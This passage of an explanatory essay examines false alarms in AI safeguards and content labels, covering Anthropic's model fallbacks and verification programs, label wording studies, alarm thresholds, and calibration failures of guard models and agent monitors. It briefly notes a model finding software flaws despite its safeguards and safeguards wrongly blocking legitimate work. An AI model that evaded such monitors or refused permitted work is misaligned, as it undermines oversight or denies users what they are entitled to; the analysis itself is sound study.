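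Part of the reduction came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to help users find software flaws, but not to write exploits for them. Suppose 60 out of 100 interventions disappeared, and requests to find flaws had triggered 40 of those 60. The new rule would then account for 40 and a more accurate classifier for at most 20. Anthropic did not publish the actual split. The new rule may well be sensible, because defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them, but it isn't evidence of better detection. Anthropic now openly allows much of what alarmed the government in June, when Fable 5 identified flaws despite its safeguards.

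The announcement gives a rough measure of how much the remaining safeguards lower performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On a programming test called Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Anthropic says interventions probably lowered Fable's results because a weaker model completed the flagged tasks. On a computer-use test, any task that triggered an intervention scored zero. Some of the five-point gap on Terminal-Bench could be chance, and some of the interventions could have been correct under Anthropic's rules. Comparing the two versions is still more informative than counting complaints, because it measures how much work the safeguards disrupt.

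The safeguards had also become a commercial problem. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, said customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Perla's business benefits when customers use several models, but his complaint is consistent with others from that summer. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was being cautious at first and would improve the safeguards over time, so it had planned some loosening before it knew how customers would respond.

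In August, Anthropic reported 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in general. In September, it applied the figure more narrowly, to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The narrower description is more useful because it shows who benefits. Fable 5.1 still sent requests about life-science research and development to an Opus model.

Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. MacRumors (2026) listed its improvements as better coding, reasoning and vision, clearer communication and faster output. None of these shows whether false alarms became more or less common after September.

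### Verifying users

A classifier can't always tell from a request alone whether it is harmful. A security consultant and a criminal may ask for the same exploit. Retraining the classifier on more requests won't reveal who the user is or whether they have permission, so Anthropic has set up programs that check users in advance and relax some safeguards for those it approves.

The Cyber Verification Program gives approved users some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards for defensive security work. In September Anthropic planned to add Mythos-class models. The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 for research and development. The model's other safeguards, including those for cybersecurity, remain in place.

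Suppose the public sends 1,000 requests for exploits, 990 legitimate and 10 malicious. Blocking all of them produces 990 false alarms. If a verification program admits the people behind 600 of the legitimate requests and one of the malicious ones, false alarms fall to 390, but one malicious request gets through. Precision, the share of blocked requests that are malicious, rises from 1% to 2.3%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much damage the one malicious user can do with a less restricted model.

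Verification is more like Gmail's 2026 program for political senders than Gmail's 2022 exemption for them, because it adds information about the user and keeps other safeguards running. But it helps only people who can get approval. Students, hobbyists and independent researchers may have legitimate reasons for a request but no employer to vouch for them. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to a set of organizations in the United States, so a hospital's security team in another country still had to accept the fallback.

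## What vague warnings fail to tell people, and what better wording does

When Fable 5 passed a request to a weaker model, users at least learned from the notice that a classifier had fired. Many labels could be more informative, but rewording them helps little if the software behind them treats different things the same way.

In an invented example, a feed contains 1,000 images. AI generated 100 of them, photographers lightly edited 270 with AI tools, and the other 630 involved no AI. The platform's software finds 80 of the generated images and all 270 edited ones and puts the same label on all 350, so only 23% of the labeled images are AI-generated.

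The label "Made with AI" would mislead readers about the 270 edited photographs. "AI info" would be true of all 350 labeled images, but readers would learn nothing new. A labeled image would still have a 23% chance of being AI-generated, compared with 10% for an image picked at random.

Suppose engineers then improve the software so that it can distinguish generated images from edited photographs. It mislabels nine edited photographs as generated and makes no other mistakes.

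| Label | Images | AI-generated images | Share AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for both kinds, whatever its wording | 350 | 80 | 23% |
| Separate label: "AI-generated" | 89 | 80 | 90% |
| Separate label: "Edited with AI" | 261 | 0 | 0% |
| No label, under either system | 650 | 20 | 3% |

The gain comes from separating the different cases that trigger a label. If the platform had written "AI-generated" on all 350 images, the label would have been wrong on more than three-quarters of them. But the wording also has to differ between cases, because otherwise readers can't tell them apart. Meta began to separate generated pictures from edited ones in September 2024 but kept the words "AI info" for both.

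People disagree about how to separate AI-generated from AI-assisted content, and the European Commission removed the distinction from the second draft of its labeling code. The amount of editing is an imperfect guide, according to an article in Tech Policy Press, because a single AI-generated swear word in a real interview with President Biden could mislead people about his temperament.

### General and specific warnings

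A warning that applies to everything doesn't help readers decide what to doubt. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, compared such a warning with tags on particular headlines. In May 2017 they recruited 2,994 Americans online and showed most of them three true political headlines and six false ones, laid out as on Facebook. Some participants first read general advice on spotting misleading articles, modeled on a message Facebook had sent its users. Some saw tags on four of the six false headlines. The tags read either "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking organizations.

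Participants rated a false headline as somewhat or very accurate 29% of the time when it had no warning. A "Disputed" tag cut that to 19% and a "Rated false" tag to 16%, a small but statistically significant difference. Clayton and colleagues suggest that "Disputed" may make the platform look unsure whether it agrees with the fact-checkers.

The general advice lowered belief in false headlines by 0.08 points on a four-point scale and in true headlines by 0.12 points. Both effects are small, but the advice made people more suspicious without making them better at telling true headlines from false ones.

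The experiment tagged only false headlines, so it can't show how much damage "Rated false" does when the fact-checkers are wrong. Also, neither tag measurably reduced people's stated willingness to share a headline.

A blunt tag does not always work either. Another survey experiment tested responses to Donald Trump's claim that the United States had tested more people for COVID-19 than all other countries combined. Tagging the claim as false did not change how accurate people thought it was, and made them more willing to share it. People who saw a journalist's fact check were much less likely to believe the claim, so the explanation seems to have persuaded people when the tag alone did not.

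### What people infer from a missing label

Labels also affect how people see unlabeled items. If a platform tags some false headlines, readers may assume the rest have passed a check. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) name this inference in *The Implied Truth Effect* and show that it can be rational.

A simplified version of their argument assumes that fact-checkers never make mistakes. If a reader thinks that a share *p* of headlines is true and that fact-checkers tag a share *c* of the false ones, then

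*P*(true | no tag) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

If half of all headlines are true and fact-checkers tag half of the false ones, an untagged headline has a 67% chance of being true. If they tag only 10% of the false ones, the chance is 53%, barely higher than the 50% it would be with no tagging. How much a missing tag should reassure readers therefore depends on how thorough the checking is, which they usually don't know.

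In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines on a scale from 0 (not at all accurate) to 1 (very accurate). Half of them saw the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. This group gave the tagged headlines an average rating of 0.187, while the group that saw no tags gave false headlines 0.220. But the group that saw tags rated the untagged false headlines slightly higher, at 0.229. It also rated true headlines higher, at 0.542 compared with 0.530.

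These participants reasonably inferred that an untagged headline was probably true, since 12 of the 18 were. But the same inference also made the six untagged false headlines more believable.

The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a red "FALSE" stamp on three-quarters of the false ones. The effects were much larger:

| Headlines | No stamps anywhere | Some false headlines stamped "FALSE" |
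|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% |
| False, not stamped | 29.8% | 36.2% |
| True, not stamped | 40.9% | 44.5% |

The stamps still did more good than harm. With three-quarters of false headlines stamped, participants would have shared about 21% of all false headlines, down from 29.8%. If people reacted the same way when a platform stamped fewer than about a third of false headlines, the stamps would increase the sharing of false news overall. But they might well react less, since the researchers had told these participants that 75% of the headlines had been fact-checked.

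A third group saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines as well. The implied truth effect then disappeared and reversed slightly, because a missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. A platform could get some of the same benefit by stating that unlabeled items are unchecked, although the experiment did not test that.

Not every study has found the effect. Clayton and colleagues found no statistically significant change in belief in untagged headlines, but their estimates were about as large as an earlier one by Pennycook and a colleague, and their sample was too small to detect an effect of that size. The studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The evidence is more divided on AI labels, which don't indicate whether content is true.

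### What readers take "AI-generated" to mean

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, put labels on news headlines in two experiments with 4,976 people. In the first, participants saw 16 headlines, half true and half written by ChatGPT. The label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average. The label "False" lowered them by 9.33 points, so readers did not treat the two labels as equivalent.

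The AI label had a similar effect on true and false headlines. It also hurt wrongly labeled headlines written by people about as much, so the false alarms did real but small harm.

The second experiment tested what people thought the label meant. Some participants got no explanation. Others read that a journalist had written the article and AI had improved its style, that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, or that AI had chosen the topic and written everything. The label had no significant effect on people who read that AI had improved the style or written a first draft. Without an explanation, it lowered ratings about as much as when people believed AI had done all the work.

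So readers interpreted the vague label in the most extreme way. This undermines one of the main reasons for using vague wording, which is to avoid accusing people of something the evidence does not support. Altay and Gilardi did not test the even vaguer label "AI info", which readers might interpret differently.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, also found that an explanation helps. They showed 3,861 British adults, chosen at random from postal addresses, an article about a universal basic income. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. Some participants had first read a short text about what generative AI can do and how the news media increasingly use it. Reading this text reduced the label's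 effect, though the researchers had expected the opposite.

The label also reduced interest in the policy, but it did not change support for it or make people more worried about misinformation in general. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages persuade people just as well with an AI label. A reader can evidently think an article is less accurate and still be persuaded by it.

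For misleading images, the choice of words matters more. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27 and "False" by 0.23. Those two labels also made people less willing to share the post, while "AI-Generated" barely affected sharing.

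In the second experiment, a label saying both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations, the largest effect of any wording. But every image in the study was misleading, so the stronger wording was always justified.

The terms used in labels also mean different things to people. A study in the United States, Mexico, Brazil, India and China, described by MIT Media Lab, found that people associate "AI generated" with content made using AI, but "manipulated" and "deepfake" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that much AI-generated content is not misleading and that much misleading content is made without AI. A deployer that wants to warn people about deception therefore needs to detect deception, for which an AI detector is a poor substitute.

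### When readers use an AI label to judge truth

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested what happens when readers treat "AI-generated" as meaning "false". They showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each post paired a true or false claim with an AI-generated or human-made image, with six posts for each combination. One group saw no labels, another saw correct "AI-Generated" labels, and another saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

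Labels helped people reject false claims that came with AI-generated images, raising the share they judged correctly from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI-generated images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false than people who saw no labels.

This result depends on the mix of posts. Half of the AI-generated images accompanied true claims, so the label did not indicate whether a claim was true, and people who relied on it would do worse. Relying on the label would help in a feed where nine out of ten AI-generated news pictures were deceptive. The researchers had to write the true captions for the AI-generated images themselves because they could not find enough real examples.

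Altay and Gilardi, by contrast, found no significant effect on unlabeled headlines. The difference may come from the medium, since a picture looks more like evidence than a headline does, or from how the two studies asked about belief. *Drowning in AI Slop*, a 2026 review of the research, lists studies on both sides. It also mentions two 2026 studies in which people engaged less with content labeled as AI, unlike the participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues.

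Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held discussions with 18 people. Many said they would lose confidence in the labels if they saw mistakes. In the survey, however, participants kept using the labels as a clue even when a third were wrong. They may not have noticed the errors, since the survey took about ten minutes. Trust could still decline over months of use.

### More obedience without more understanding

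Google's redesign of Chrome's certificate warning shows that people can follow a warning without understanding it. Felt and colleagues designed the new version to help users understand the danger and turn back more often. They replaced technical language about certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and explained that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or card details.

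Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that they had failed to get people to understand the threat, which many still misunderstood in short surveys. Yet the share who heeded the warning rose from 37% to 62%. The researchers credited the layout, which had a bright "Back to safety" button and hid the option to proceed behind a small link marked "Advanced".

A deployer would call this a success if it measured only obedience, but a failure if it measured only comprehension. Whether obedience or comprehension matters more depends on how often the warning is right. If an attacker is intercepting the connection, someone who turns back without knowing why is as safe as someone who understands. But if the site's administrator has merely let a certificate expire, the new design turns more people away from a harmless site, and better understanding might have helped them distinguish this from an attack.

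### Colors and probability words

In 2011, the United States replaced a vague system of terrorism warnings that it had introduced in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. The system rated the risk on a scale of five colors, from green to red. The national level never fell below yellow, the middle color. A traveler who heard that it had risen to orange learned that officials were more worried, but usually not what they were worried about or what to do differently.

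Under the new system, the Department of Homeland Security would issue an alert only for a credible threat. Each alert would describe the threat as far as secrecy allowed, recommend precautions and carry an expiry date, so that it would not stay in place indefinitely as the yellow level had. But by December 2015 the department had issued no alerts, because no threat had met the standard. It then added a third kind of notice, the bulletin, for general trends in terrorism.

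An agency that must make its warnings specific may rarely have enough evidence to issue one. Issuing fewer warnings can be an improvement if the old ones gave people no useful information, but it also creates pressure to bring back a vaguer category. There is no good measure of whether either system made anyone safer.

Words for probability also cause trouble, because they sound more precise than they are. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the report, meant a chance of about 65%, but when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

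The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a chance of at least 90%, but the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that many readers take it to mean a much lower chance, even with the definitions at hand. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words in the sentence.

On a label, that could read "About 9 in 10 images with this label are AI-generated." The deployer would have to measure the figure and keep it up to date, because it depends on the share of all images that are AI-generated. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were AI-generated and the software made errors at the same rates as before, it would correctly label 8 and wrongly label about 10, so fewer than 5 in 10 labeled images would be AI-generated. The "likely" verdict from OpenAI's withdrawn text classifier had the same problem.

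Some people in the discussions held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues worried that a probability would be hard to interpret, but one group thought it would let users decide for themselves. A single number for all images with the same label, updated every few months, is probably easier to understand than a separate score for each image, but nobody in these studies compared the two.

### Writing a better label

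The evidence most strongly supports telling people what the system detected. Tags on particular headlines worked better than general advice, "Rated false" worked somewhat better than "Disputed", and explaining what AI had done removed most of the unwarranted suspicion. A label on a retouched photograph could read "The photographer's software recorded an AI edit to part of this picture." This is longer than "AI info", but it makes clear that AI did not invent the scene.

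It may also help to say why someone used AI. According to a research summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), people responded more favorably to AI-generated news pictures when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy than when it said it used them to save money or gave no reason. Even with the privacy explanation, the pictures reduced trust in the publisher compared with photographs.

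Most of the evidence for stating how sure the system is comes from research on forecasts and intelligence reports, so it is less certain that this works on a phone screen. People also read only a few words of a label. A deployer might put "AI-generated (about 9 in 10 correct)" on the picture and the rest behind a click, as long as the visible part makes sense on its own, because almost nobody clicked on Instagram's labels.

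Telling readers what they can do is easiest when one choice is clearly safer, as with Chrome's "Back to safety" button. For a doubtful war photograph, the closest equivalent would be a link to the unedited original, if one exists, or to a fact check. The pandemic experiment suggests that a fact check persuades people better than a bare tag, but it only helps if they open it. Better wording also won't stop people from tuning out a label they see many times a day.

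### Whether precise wording makes mistakes worse

One objection to precise labels is that they do more harm when they are wrong. A photographer may not mind "AI info" on a genuine picture, but "AI-generated" amounts to an accusation of faking it. People in the discussion groups raised the same concern about artists and politicians, and one group wanted creators to be able to appeal.

In the example of 1,000 images, the single vague label was applied to 270 edited photographs, while "AI-generated" was applied to only nine. The precise label would do more total harm only if each of its mistakes were more than 30 times as damaging as one by the vague label (270 ÷ 9). In the experiment by Altay and Gilardi, the word "False" reduced ratings about 3.5 times as much as the AI label did. This is a rough guide at best, because the experiment measured readers' ratings instead of lost work or reputation,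 but a 30-fold difference in harm seems unlikely for most photographers.

It could be realistic for a few of them. If one of the nine is a news photographer and an editor drops the picture from a front page, that loss may outweigh dozens of mild annoyances. The platform can reduce the damage by reviewing such cases quickly and by using its plainest wording only when it has its most reliable evidence, such as a record that an image generator attached to the file.

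The objection is much stronger if the detector can't tell editing from generating. "AI-generated" would then be wrong on 270 of the 350 images, and their photographers would have good reason to complain. The platform could still say precisely what it knew with the label "This file records the use of an AI tool", which is true of all 350 images and makes no claim about how much AI changed. Readers still wouldn't know which pictures AI had generated, but they would know what the platform had found, and a photographer who had only removed some dust could explain the label to them.

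## Setting thresholds so that an alarm still means something

Even a precisely worded label is uninformative if the detector puts it on almost everything. How often an alarm is right depends on the detector's threshold. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, gives a rule for choosing that threshold.

### The threshold rule

The rule measures evidence with a likelihood ratio, the number of times more common a score is among harmful cases than among harmless ones. If 40% of harmful messages score above 0.99 and only 0.01% of harmless ones do, a score in that range has a likelihood ratio of 4,000. The deployer should flag a case when

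likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The first fraction is the number of harmless cases for every harmful one. In the example of a million messages with 100 harmful ones, it is 9,999, so only very strong evidence can outweigh the rarity of harm. The second fraction compares the two errors, as λ did for spam filters. The cost of a miss is the harm that a flag would have prevented. Swets and colleagues give a longer version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

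This is the earlier test of whether a flag is accurate enough to act on, rearranged to separate the base rate from the evidence. Suppose the scores of the million messages fall into four groups:

| Score | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 30 | 500 | 600 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 25 | 9,400 | 27 |
| Below 0.5 | 5 | 989,900 | 0.05 |

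If letting a harmful message through is five times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the required ratio is 9,999 ÷ 5, or about 2,000. Only the top group meets it, so the deployer blocks 40 harmful messages and 100 harmless ones. Blocking the next group too would stop 30 more harmful messages, which would justify at most 150 false alarms, but it would cause 500.

A milder action, such as a label, has a lower threshold. If failing to label a harmful message is 20 times as bad as labeling a harmless one, the required ratio drops to about 500 and the second group qualifies. The deployer could then block the top group and label the second.

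### The error trade-off curve

The same figures trace the curve introduced earlier, called the ROC curve, with the false positive rate along the bottom and the hit rate up the side. In the bottom left corner, the detector flags nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.99 raises the hit rate to 40% and the false positive rate to only 0.01%. At 0.9 the rates are 70% and 0.06%, and at 0.5 they are 95% and 1%. Catching the last five harmful messages would mean flagging everything, which is the top right corner.

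The curve therefore starts steep and flattens out. Its slope at any point is the likelihood ratio there, so following the rule means lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the required ratio. A useless detector produces a straight diagonal line because it flags harmful and harmless messages at the same rate.

Researchers often summarize a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that the detector scores a random harmful case higher than a random harmless one. The area is 0.5 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. But when harm is rare, the deployer can use only thresholds with very low false alarm rates, at the left edge of the graph, and two detectors with equal areas can perform very differently there.

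### Wrong costs and changing base rates

The threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of how much worse a miss is than a wrong block. If a miss in the example is 20 times as bad instead of five times, the deployer should block the second group as well, adding 500 false alarms. Few deployers could say with confidence which figure is right.

Leaving out a cost can even reverse which option looks cheaper. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, cite an American estimate that a missed case of lead poisoning costs $6,159 and a correctly diagnosed one $4,361. Most of each figure is indirect cost from the damage to the patient. Counting only direct medical costs, a missed case costs $63 and a diagnosed one $1,463, so it would seem cheapest never to diagnose anyone.

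A deployer that counts only complaints makes a similar mistake. Suppose 2% of wrongly blocked senders complain, but only 0.1% of people who receive a harmful message do. The deployer will then overstate the harm of a false alarm relative to a miss by a factor of 20. This raises the required ratio for blocking from 2,000 to 40,000. No group of messages reaches that ratio, so the deployer concludes that it should block nothing.

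Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate without mentioning false alarms. The systems produced so many false alarms that officials wondered whether one true alarm in 20 was enough to keep pilots responding quickly.

Even with the right costs, a threshold can become wrong when the base rate changes. Kaivanto and Steel show this with a hypothetical tuberculosis test, assuming that a false alarm costs 1/400 as much as a miss everywhere:

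| Place | Base rate | Required likelihood ratio | Best false positive rate | Resulting hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 5.0 | 1.6% | 13.6% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 2.1 | 10.3% | 40.1% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 0.28 | 78% | 96.4% |

The test and the costs are the same in each row, yet the best false positive rate ranges from under 2% to 78%. Makers of real HIV tests did not adjust their thresholds for such differences. According to Swets and colleagues, they chose thresholds for screening donated blood and kept them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. The thresholds were also the same for low-risk blood donors, about 30 in 100,000 of whom had the virus, and for visitors to methadone clinics, where 45,000 in 100,000 had it.

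Base rates for online content can change much faster. A threshold for fake videos that suits a quiet month may be far too strict in the first week of a war.

### Calibrating safety classifiers

To apply the rule, a deployer needs scores that distinguish cases finely and keep the same meaning over time. Recent tests of AI-based classifiers have found problems with both.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to cap a classifier's false alarm rate before it goes into use. Suppose the deployer wants to flag at most 1% of harmless emails. The deployer runs the classifier on 2,000 emails that people have confirmed as harmless, then flags a new email only if no more than 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. If new harmless emails resemble the 2,000, the chance of flagging one is at most 1%.

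They compared this method with an ordinary threshold chosen on a separate set of emails, using two older general-purpose models to score emails for signs of phishing or spam:

| Model | False positive rate, ordinary threshold | False positive rate, new method | Hit rate, ordinary threshold | Hit rate, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

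Both models met the limit, but GPT-4o missed nearly half of the bad emails. It used only ten different scores, so the deployer could not choose a threshold between one that was slightly too lenient and one that was far too strict. Averaging three runs produced finer scores and raised the hit rate to 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

Guard models that reason before they answer can be even harder to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that one such model scored 99.8% of cases at almost exactly 0 or 1. When false positives were limited to 1%, its hit rate fell to about a tenth of its earlier level.

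The limit can also fail when harmless traffic changes. Bista and colleagues set a threshold for another model to flag at most 1% of one collection of harmless emails, but it flagged 2.1% of a different collection. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes a worse failure in a safeguard for AI agents. When the tasks and formats changed, a threshold that had raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model and 69 of 192 from another. For the first model, raising the threshold to that level had also cut detection of real problems from 11 of 19 to 1.

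Changing the model has a similar effect. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six small models that decide when software should offer help, and finds that the threshold needed for a 2% false alarm rate varies more than threefold among them. A deployer that swaps models but keeps the old threshold won't know its new error rates until it measures them.

### Checking flagged cases twice

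A second check can remove many false alarms without a better first detector. Suppose the first stage flags every message that scores above 0.5, which is 95 of the 100 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones. A slower, more careful check then keeps 95% of the flagged harmful messages and 2% of the flagged harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first stage | 95 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
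| After the second stage | 90 | 200 | 31% |

The second stage checks only about 1% of the messages, so the deployer can use a larger model or human reviewers. Anthropic's newer classifiers also save computation this way. But the second stage wrongly clears five of the harmful messages that the first stage flagged, so they get through along with the five that the first stage missed.

The arithmetic assumes that the two stages make independent errors, meaning the second stage is no more likely to flag a harmless message that the first flagged than any other harmless message. That is often unrealistic, because both may flag a novelist's murder scene, for example. If the second stage flagged 20% of the harmless messages it received instead of 2%, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 4.3%. The deployer should therefore test the second stage on messages the first has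 already flagged.

Two checks may also be too few when harm is very rare. Swets and colleagues cite a calculation for HIV testing of a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom would have the virus. An employee who tested positive on both a screening test and a confirmatory test had only a 13% chance of being infected.

Another arrangement sends doubtful cases to the second stage whether or not the first stage would have flagged them. *SafeLens* (2026), a system for screening videos, lets a fast model decide when it is at least 90% confident and passes the rest to a slower one. This can catch some harmful cases that the fast model would have let through, but not those it confidently misjudges. Confidence isn't always reliable, either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that two of the most accurate guard models it tested gave less reliable confidence estimates than a competitor.

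### Graded alarms

An alarm with one threshold gives the same signal for a borderline case and a near-certain one. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has several thresholds and a different signal for each level of certainty. They found that it helped people respond to alarms while doing a difficult task.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested alarm systems with different numbers of levels in a simulated chemical plant. Forty-four students did arithmetic while an alarm system checked 100 containers and raised 68 alerts. They could order a repair after each alert but could not check whether the alert was true. The researchers had told them how often each kind of alert was true.

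| System | Message: the molecular weight is … | Alerts that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | "too high" | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Two kinds | "too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | "potentially too high" | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Three kinds | "too high" | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| | "probably too high" | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| | "potentially too high" | 18% | 1 of 34 |

With graded alerts, students answered every strong alert and ignored most weak ones. They made fewer unnecessary repairs but did not miss significantly fewer faulty containers. Students with three kinds of alert almost never answered the weakest, so they may have been treating the system as a simpler alarm with a higher threshold.

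Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, also tested a system with only one kind of alert and a stricter threshold. People who used it missed fewer faults than those using any other system in the study, even though the alarm missed more. Presumably they took it more seriously because it was right more often. If so, the best way to make an alarm informative may sometimes be to sound it less often rather than to add alert levels.

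Graded alerts brought no overall benefit in a flight simulation either. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots keep a cursor on target while watching for aircraft that might come too close. In the first experiment, adding a middle alert level for close calls sped up responses when the cursor was easy to control and slowed them when it was hard, the opposite of what the 1988 study would suggest. The pilots also did better with an alarm prone to false alarms than with one that missed more conflicts. Unlike the students in the chemical plant, they could check each alert on a traffic display, which made false alarms less harmful and the extra level less useful.

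Most people who see a label on a post are more like the students, because they can't easily check whether the label is right. But nobody has told them how often such labels are right, so a deployer that copies the graded design should also publish the precision of each level.

Bista and colleagues tie each level to an action. They propose reversible automatic blocking only for scores that at most 0.5% of harmless emails reach. Emails with weaker evidence against them go to a specialist or an ordinary analyst, and the rest go through. The levels should match what the evidence justifies, because a deployer could use a new middle level to respond more weakly to cases it used to block correctly.

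### More cancers found, with no more false alarms

Every adjustment so far takes the detector's accuracy as given and changes only which errors it makes. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows what better detection can do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their breast X-rays.

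In the standard group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, AI first scored the X-ray from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one read the rest. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 of 420 (80.5%) | 262 of 355 (73.8%) |
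| Cancers diagnosed later, within two years | 82 | 93 |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The difference in false positives was not statistically significant. Precision rose from about 25% to 30%, which suggests that the radiologists did not find more cancers just by lowering their threshold, since that should have flagged many more healthy women too. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

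The hit rate rose mostly because screening with AI found 76 more cancers. The number diagnosed in the next two years fell by only 11, which could be chance. Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that AI improved detection than that it prevented dangerous misses. It also used only one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, with fairly experienced radiologists.

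Here too, the meaning of a score can change between software versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the version used in the trial with a newer one on Norwegian X-rays. Of the cancers found at screening, 93.5% received a score of 10 from the newer version, compared with 87.1% from the older one. A clinic that updates the software should therefore check whether its rule for assigning a second reader still makes sense.

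### What a deployer should measure and publish

The Swedish researchers could count misses because they followed the women for two years. Most deployers never learn what happened in the cases their detector didn't flag, so they have to look for misses themselves.

Precision is easier to measure. The deployer takes a random sample of flagged cases and has people judge whether each flag was right. Swets and colleagues warn that the system under test must not influence the decision about what is true, so reviewers shouldn't see the detector's score.

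To find misses, reviewers also have to judge unflagged cases. If the deployer in the example blocks only messages that score above 0.99, it misses 60 harmful ones among nearly a million others. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged messages would contain fewer than one of them on average. It is more efficient to sample heavily where misses are likely and then scale up the results:

| Score | Unflagged messages | Reviewed | Harmful messages found, on average | Estimated misses |
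|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 530 | All | 30 | 30 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 9,425 | 1,000 | 2.7 | 25 |
| Below 0.5 | 989,905 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 0 to 300 |

The last row is a range because the sample will probably contain no harmful messages. Finding none in 10,000 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or about 300 messages. The deployer should report that range instead of zero. It can narrow the range by reviewing more messages or by planting known harmful examples to see whether the detector finds them, though planted examples may be easier to detect than real ones.

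Deployers should also publish the number of appeals and their outcomes, but these can't replace a sample. Suppose 10 of the 100 wrongly blocked senders appeal and 8 succeed. The deployer could report that it reversed only 6% of its 140 blocks, although 71% of the 140 were wrong. A high success rate among appeals is still a useful warning, and the reversed cases can help engineers improve the detector.

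When a deployer softens an intervention, it should publish the hit rate and the false positive rate before and after the change. It should measure both by applying the old and new settings to the same sample of cases under the same rules. For a label or a warning, the deployer also needs to test whether people still notice and understand it.

### Who should set the costs

Any threshold implies a judgment about which mistakes are worse, even if nobody made it deliberately. Kaivanto and Steel show how to infer that judgment from the threshold. If the deployer in the example also blocks messages that score between 0.9 and 0.99, it accepts 500 more false alarms to stop 30 more harmful messages. That makes sense only if a miss is at least 17 times as bad as a false alarm. If the deployer publishes its error rates, outsiders can calculate this figure and dispute it, though they can't infer the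 deployer's motives from it.

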